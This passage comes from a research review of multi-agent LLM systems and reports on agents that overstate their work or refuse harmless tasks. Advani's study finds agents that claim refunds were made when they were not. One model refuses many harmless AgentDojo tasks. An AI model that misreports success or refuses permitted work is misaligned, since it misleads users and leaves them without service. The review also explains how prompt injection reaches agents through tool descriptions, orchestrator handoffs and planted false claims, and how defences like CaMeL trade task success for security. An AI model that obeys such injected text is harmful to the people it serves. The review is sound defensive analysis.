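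These data policies have a weaker foundation than the fixed program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which develops a formal theory of such systems, points out that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound. If a program sets a variable only when an untrusted condition holds, the variable can keep its trusted label when the condition fails, even though its value depends on that condition.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs for a simplified model of plan-then-execute agents. An agent counts as secure if everything it leaks would also leak under the same plan with a model that never obeys untrusted text. Dongol proves that an agent is secure if the system permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that each injected instruction triggers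 only one call, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing. It covers information leaks but not other unwanted actions. The restriction would also stop an agent from replying to an email after reading it.

### Security and task success on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from simulated email, Slack, banking and travel services. It contains 97 user tasks and, in its first version, 629 security tests, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal. Code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

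An early defence had GPT-4o choose the tools it needed before it read any data. This lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. In a related test, undefended GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in nearly half of the cases. The defence could not help in the 17% of cases where the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

CaMeL does better on security, but it completes fewer tasks than an undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026), which introduces a rival defence, compared the two using the model Qwen3-max. CaMeL cut attack success from 21.2% to zero, but it also cut task success without attacks from 66.3% to 43.1%. Even under attack, the undefended agent completed more of the users' tasks (55.2% against 45.2%). With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL again stopped every attack but completed less than half as many tasks as the undefended agent.

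Developers of rival defences may not have got the best out of CaMeL. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's creators, also found large losses. They split AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under an orchestrator and compared an undefended system with multi-CaMeL, a version of CaMeL for several agents:

| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL | Attacks successful, undefended | Attacks successful, multi-CaMeL |
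|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 66.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0% |

Success rates fell less for stronger models. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. On the 45 tasks it did not refuse, its success rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%. Some of the security gain for weaker models may come from their failures, because an agent that rarely finishes a task will also rarely finish an attack.

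Using a fixed plan lowered GPT-5.5's task success by 20.6 points, although the attacks it blocked had not worked on the model without it. But AgentDojo's standard attacks are not the strongest available. In a public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and between 0.5% and 8.5% succeeded, depending on the model. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers 19 models, found that greater capability did not by itself make a model robust. The reason to use a fixed plan is that its guarantee doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks.

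The guarantee holds only for text that the planner never reads, and a planner normally has to read tool descriptions to write its plan. In the *ToolFence* tests, CaMeL reduced the success rate of attacks through altered tool descriptions from 38.1% to 12.3%.

### Handoffs that undo the protection

Protecting each agent separately is not enough when one agent writes instructions for another. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested a system in which every agent ran its own copy of CaMeL, and 0.5% of attacks still succeeded with GPT-4.1 and 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each successful attack, the orchestrator had inserted text from an untrusted source into its request to another agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the attacker's step to its plan.

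Multi-CaMeL closes this gap by splitting every handoff into an instruction and data. The receiving planner reads the instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output. The receiving program can use the data, but the planner can't read it. The interpreter enforces the split in code.

In the refund system, the harness would have to keep the consolidated state out of the planner's instructions, but developers often paste the latest summary into the next agent's prompt.

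### Plans that cannot adapt

Most task failures in these multi-agent tests occurred because the planner committed to a program before it saw any data, and the data then required a step that the program didn't contain. An ordinary agent could have added that step.

A fixed plan can include alternatives. For example, the refund program could search the shop's general policy if the seller's page is empty. This works best when the planner can predict what might happen, which is harder on a computer screen than in a database. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write complete branching plans for operating a computer it could not see. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models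 that could look at the screen.

AgentDojo probably understates this drawback. According to *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more dynamic tasks, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan. AgentDojo also has few of the harmless instructions that an agent should follow on real pages, such as a request to log in before checkout.

A fixed plan can also make the final answer less reliable when there is no attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a database agent with a fixed plan can't judge whether the results are sufficient to answer the question. Peters-Gill and colleagues observed this on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. When an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period. The parent agent's program was already written, so it continued with the substitute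 data. The refund system would make the same mistake if the policy lookup returned the rules for a different kind of lamp and no later step checked for the mismatch.

The AssetOpsBench scores provide little evidence of how honestly the systems reported such gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues excluded 29 of the 141 tasks that would have tested this, because the data those tasks asked for did not exist.

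A developer can relax the fixed plan and still check each action. In *ToolFence*, a model that sees only the user's request and a reviewed list of tools first draws up the permitted calls, including exact values such as the recipient of a payment. The agent then chooses its steps as it goes, while code rejects any call outside those limits. A separate reviewer can approve steps that the list left out. In its developers' own test with Qwen3-max, ToolFence completed 64.3% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 66.3% for the undefended agent, and no attack succeeded. In another benchmark, attacks that unfolded over many steps succeeded 29.4% of the time.

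### False claims in the answer

Now suppose the seller's policy page falsely states that the marketplace never refunds lamps, but contains no instruction. Both lookups run, every agent follows the plan, and no security check fails. But the summarizer writes "policy: no refunds on lamps", and the finalizer tells the customer that she can't have her money back.

A finalizer without tools is much like CaMeL's quarantined model. An instruction hidden in the state can't make it call a tool, but can still change what it writes. In Dongol's model of the two-model design, an injection can only corrupt an answer. This greatly reduces the risk of stolen data or unauthorised payments, but helps much less against false statements, because the customer reads the answer.

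*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups CaMeL with other systems that check an agent's actions against a fixed policy outside the model. Such a policy can't block a false sentence in a reply, because writing one requires no forbidden action. Debenedetti and colleagues warned of this gap in 2024, giving the example of a hotel listing that alters a tool's result so that the agent recommends the hotel.

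AgentDojo's results don't show how often protected systems repeat planted claims. As *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) points out, most evaluations test whether the model executed the injected instruction and whether its response remains useful. AgentDojo's code can mark a wrong answer as a failed task, but the score doesn't distinguish answers that repeat an attacker's claim from answers that are wrong for other reasons.

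Telling the finalizer to be sceptical may not be enough. In simulated tool-use tests, *Beyond Belief* (2026) found that models could act on false notices they had explicitly said they distrusted. Warning the models in advance only partly protected them.

A more promising approach is to label untrusted text and keep the label when a model summarizes it. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) built a plan-first system in which a summary of an untrusted email remains untrusted, however carefully a model has rewritten it. If the consolidated state kept such labels, the finalizer could at least write "according to the seller's page, lamps are not refundable" instead of stating the rule as fact.

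Strict use of the labels lowers task success. With gpt-5.4-nano, the system completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's tasks when it only fixed the plan in advance, and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. When it also refused to let untrusted values into sensitive tool calls, no attack succeeded, but task success fell to 29.0%. The check stopped about half of all runs because many legitimate tasks depend on outside information. Girrens and Wang's system can apply the same check to text shown to the user, replacing anything that fails with a redaction marker. A refund system that did this to every seller's policy would withhold true policies from customers along with false ones.

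Restricting a field to a few permitted values is less burdensome. If the policy field accepts only "refundable", "not refundable" or "unknown", it can't carry an instruction to the finalizer, though the value could still be false if the seller lied. To catch that, the system needs a source the seller can't edit, such as the marketplace's refund rules.

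## Failures recorded in real runs and reported by developers

In most of the experiments so far, researchers created the fault themselves by changing a figure, breaking a tool or planting an instruction. Other researchers have studied records of ordinary runs to learn which faults arise on their own, and some companies have described how their own agent systems behave. The recorded runs mostly come from benchmarks rather than customers, and the companies have products to sell, so both kinds of evidence need checking against the experiments.

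### The MAST study of 1,642 runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks, including MetaGPT and Magentic-One. Expert annotators studied 150 runs and sorted the failures into 14 types, called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The annotators agreed closely (Cohen's kappa 0.88). A language model then labelled the larger collection, and its kappa with the experts was 0.77. The two human annotators in Jang and colleagues' clinical study reached only 0.41, perhaps because it is harder to judge whether a medical claim is false than to see that a run ended too early.

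The 14 types fall into three groups. System design problems, such as ambiguous instructions, account for 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3%, and weak verification for 23.5%. These figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all recorded failures, not of runs. The shares vary between the paper's charts, so small differences between types mean little.

Five of the types are especially relevant to a system with a finalizer. The examples show how each might appear in the refund system:

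| Type of failure | Example | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| An agent withholds information | The summarizer knows that the policy lookup timed out but doesn't mention it | 0.85% |
| An agent ignores another's input | The finalizer reads "lookup failed" and promises a refund anyway | 1.9% |
| The run ends too early | The planner stops before the policy lookup | 6.2% |
| Verification is missing or incomplete | No agent checks that the policy field has a value | 8.2% |
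| Verification is incorrect | A reviewer approves a refund that the policy rules out | 9.1% |

The 0.85% rate for withheld information seems to conflict with the experiments on summaries, in which restrictions and doubts often disappeared. But Wang and colleagues knew which restrictions each handoff should contain and checked for every one, whereas someone reading a whole run can easily overlook a missing caveat. The rate also depends heavily on how withholding is defined, since Kim and colleagues found far higher rates of context omission in their own run records. Withheld information may also do more damage in a system with a strict finalizer, which has no access to a shared message pool like MetaGPT's.

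The results on verification fit the injection experiments better. Missing, incomplete and incorrect checks account for 17.3% of the recorded failures, and in Singh and Pawar's chain a reviewer without the source documents approved altered figures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure that arose without injected errors, in which the later agents in a sequential pipeline gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier agents had supplied any substantial evidence.

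Other failures leave the user with no answer. *MASLab* (2025) presents a codebase for comparing multi-agent systems and analyzes error logs from AgentVerse, which recruits a team of agents for each task. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, between 22% and 57% of the failures on three benchmarks occurred because the model did not follow the required output format. Typed state fields create the same risk, particularly with small models, but the harness can detect a badly formed field.

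*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that MAST concentrates on design faults and misses many failures that produce no error. It also cites a catalogue of 63 production incidents, which covers runaway loops, unlimited retries and exhausted token budgets. Developers notice these failures because they cost money. They may never hear about a customer who believed a wrong answer, so incident catalogues probably undercount such cases.

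### Where a wrong answer begins

MAST classifies failures by type. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the step where each wrong answer began. They collected 693 runs from seven kinds of agent, including OctoTools and Magentic-One. In 443, the agent gave a plausible but wrong final answer. Liu and colleagues call all of these hallucinations, so their definition includes simple arithmetic mistakes.

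They define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have been enough to make the answer right:

t* = min { t : correcting step t makes the final answer correct }

Suppose the refund executor searches for the policy under "electronics" instead of "lamps" and gets an empty reply. The summarizer writes "policy: none", and the finalizer promises a full refund. If the correct search would have led to the correct answer, the executor is responsible under this definition, even though a more careful finalizer could have told the customer that no policy was found. The definition always assigns responsibility to the earliest cause, so a low failure count for later agents wouldn't show that they handled the error well.

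In practice, annotators traced errors back through the records, with suggestions from language models. Before they discussed their disagreements, they chose the same step 77.9% of the time. The wrong answers began in these ways:

| Source of the first error | Runs | Closest role in the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| False assumption or wrong subgoal in the plan | 67 | Planner |
| Poor search query or incorrect retrieved material | 36 | Executor |
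| Misleading summary of retrieved material | 46 | Summarizer |
| Faulty reasoning | 118 | Any agent |
| Wrong information from the user | 73 | None |
| Missing, wrong, unnecessary or conflicting tool call | 103 | Planner or executor |

These counts do not show how common each kind of error is, because Liu and colleagues balanced the categories and removed runs on which four AI judges completely agreed. However, the 46 misleading summaries show that this failure happens without an experimenter inserting it. The table also includes sources of error that most injection experiments leave out. For example, neither Singh and Pawar nor Gurram gave the system a bad plan or a user with the wrong facts. A check that compares the consolidated state with the tool results would miss both.

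Models were poor at finding the step that caused a wrong answer. Given the full record, Gemini 2.5 Pro found it in 41.1% of these runs and GPT-5 in 32.7%, compared with 8.7% for random guesses. GPT-5 reached 42.7% when it read the record one step at a time, but this used more than three times as many tokens. With the full record, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more. Tool errors were the hardest to locate. The five proprietary models tested averaged 11.6% on these, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 19.4%.

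These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Gemini was relatively good at locating misleading summaries, perhaps because the record contained both the summary and the material it misrepresented. A developer who keeps only the consolidated state can't compare the two, so the full trajectory is worth storing even if the finalizer never reads it.

### Agents that report success without achieving it

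*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines what agents tell users after a failure. In a false success, the agent claims to have completed a task when it has not. For example, an airline agent says it has sent a $686 refund to the customer's card, but the database contains no such refund.

The main data are 9,876 public runs of tau2-bench, a customer service simulation, with eight models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Code compared the final state of the simulated system with the correct one to determine whether each run had succeeded. Advani used text patterns to sort the agent's last message in each failed run into false successes, honest failures and ambiguous cases.

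| Type of service | Runs | Failed runs | False successes among failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

About 10% of all airline and retail runs, including successful ones, ended in a false success. The patterns used to detect false successes agreed with human labels on 91.5% of 200 sampled failures. However, they only match certain phrases in the last message of a failed run, so they could also flag a true statement, for example when an agent did issue the refund it mentions but got another part of the task wrong.

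False successes may have been so rare in the telecom tasks because the simulated customer could check the state of the system. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because the benchmark has just one domain of this kind. The share of false successes also varied widely by model, making up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking often wrote out reasons why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

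A second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Two of the four agent designs, including one that separates planning from execution, always wrote "success", so Advani left them out. The other two wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a status. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, but the result is another reason to have code fill in status fields.

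Advani also tested whether a language model could catch false successes by reading the record. Detection was measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random false success a higher suspicion score than a random true success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Five judge models, tested with several prompts, never exceeded 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success, although they recognised many failures that the agent had admitted.

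A much simpler classifier, trained on the wording of past runs, reached about 0.83 on new tasks. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that each method ranked as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. But half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. For important actions, Advani recommends checking the state of the system directly. In the refund system, code could check the payment database for a completed refund before the finalizer writes that the money is on its way.

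### How recorded failures compare with injected ones

Recorded runs could show how often early errors occur, which injection experiments don't measure, but none of these three sources gives that rate. MAST reports each failure type's share of all failures, and *AgentHallu* balances its categories by design, so their sizes don't reflect how often errors occur. Advani's data give a rate per run, but only for false claims at the end of a run, not for the earlier errors that caused them.

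False successes are consistent with the experiments on failed tools, in which agents often missed failures that nothing signalled and the default framework prompts gave them no guidance. An agent can easily mistake a wrong change to a customer's booking for the right one, because the wrong change may produce no error message.

Recorded failures can't show whether dividing the work caused them. The agents in tau2-bench talk to the customer and call the tools themselves, with no handoff to a finalizer, and they still made false claims. Similar claims in the records of a multi-agent system would therefore not prove that the handoff was at fault. Studying only failures makes the cause even harder to identify. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer, and acknowledges that this leaves out problems in runs that ended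 well. For example, if a reviewer skipped its check in 30% of failed runs and also in 30% of successful ones, the skipped checks would explain little about why runs failed.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes Claude's Research feature, a commercial product. A lead agent analyses the user's question, plans the research and saves the plan to memory, because the system cuts off the agent's context beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then creates subagents that search in parallel, each with its own context window. They return condensed findings, which the lead agent combines before deciding whether to order more research. Finally, a separate citation agent receives the report and the source documents and looks for the passage each claim should cite.

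The lead agent both plans the research and combines the results, so the system doesn't separate the planner from the finalizer. Like a strict finalizer, the lead agent works from other agents' summaries, but it can also ask for missing facts. The citation agent reintroduces the original documents at the last step, which a strict design never does. This could help with citation errors, many of which *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traced to the orchestrator in research systems, though finding a passage to cite is easier than confirming that it supports the claim.

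On an internal research test, a team with a Claude Opus 4 lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This appears to be a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. In one example, the team found the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing the companies among subagents, while the single agent searched one at a time and failed.

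Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to the use of more tokens. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Agents typically used about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The 90.2% gain is therefore poor evidence that dividing the work helps when token use is equal. On the related BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found almost no difference between a single agent and a centralised team.

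Extra tokens and divided work overlap as explanations, because a single context window has limited room and using several lets a system spend more tokens on a question than one agent easily could. Anthropic sells both the Research feature and access to the models behind it, so it has an interest in reporting a large gain. But it also warns that such systems are a poor fit for tasks in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, including most coding tasks.

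### Cognition's change of position

In June 2025, Walden Yan, co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against dividing work among agents in his essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Antonelli (2025), in *Context Engineering*, quotes the essay's two principles: share full agent traces, not just individual messages, and recognize that actions carry implicit decisions, which cause bad results when they conflict.

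Yan's example was a clone of the game Flappy Bird. Floyd recounts in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* that two agents, unable to see each other's work, produced mismatched parts. Giving both agents the full task did not solve the problem.

A strict finalizer breaks the first principle because it receives none of the trace. The second principle is less of a problem because only one agent writes the answer. But the summarizer also makes implicit decisions, such as leaving out the conditions on a refund, and those decisions aren't visible to the finalizer.

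The experiments only partly support the first principle. The raw log clearly helped only some of the coding models that KC and Budathoki tested, and short notes worked better than the full history in Anchan and Sen's ledger test.

Cognition has since changed its position. In April 2026, it wrote that circumstances had changed and that it had built a few specific multi-agent workflows into Devin. ZenML's *Multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* reports that, under Cognition's new approach, only one agent at a time should make changes, while other agents contribute "intelligence rather than actions". In one workflow, a reviewing agent examines Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, 58% of them severe. Devin can also divide large tasks among other Devins, each on its own virtual machine.

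The review workflow supports Bengre and Curme's advice to give reviewers a separate context, but the bug count has no control. The original agent might have found many of the same bugs if Cognition had asked it to reread its own code. Cognition also sells Devin Review, so it benefits from a high count. However, Cognition had publicly argued against multi-agent systems, so it had some reason not to reverse its position without good results.

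The two companies' accounts agree more than their titles suggest. Both favour extra agents for gathering or checking information and are wary of agents that make interdependent changes at the same time. This fits the contrast Kim and colleagues found between financial analysis and PlanCraft. Neither company reports a test in which the answer writer sees only a condensed state and cannot ask for more.

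### How common these designs are

The available accounts don't show how many deployed systems separate the planner from the answer writer. The multi-agent products listed in Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) include Claude Research, the coding tool Claude Code, which delegates subtasks, and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work on the same task in parallel. These examples show that large AI companies use multi-agent designs, but the designs differ greatly, and the list doesn't show how many other companies use them.

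Smaller developers may use simpler systems. In *12-factor Agents*, dhorthy (2025) reports from conversations with many company founders that most products sold as AI agents are not very agentic, and that the best ones are mostly ordinary software that calls a language model at a few important points. This is one developer's impression from early 2025, and the field has changed quickly since. In such a product, ordinary code would already control much of what the final model call receives, so its developers could add a status field or a check on the amount without adding another agent.
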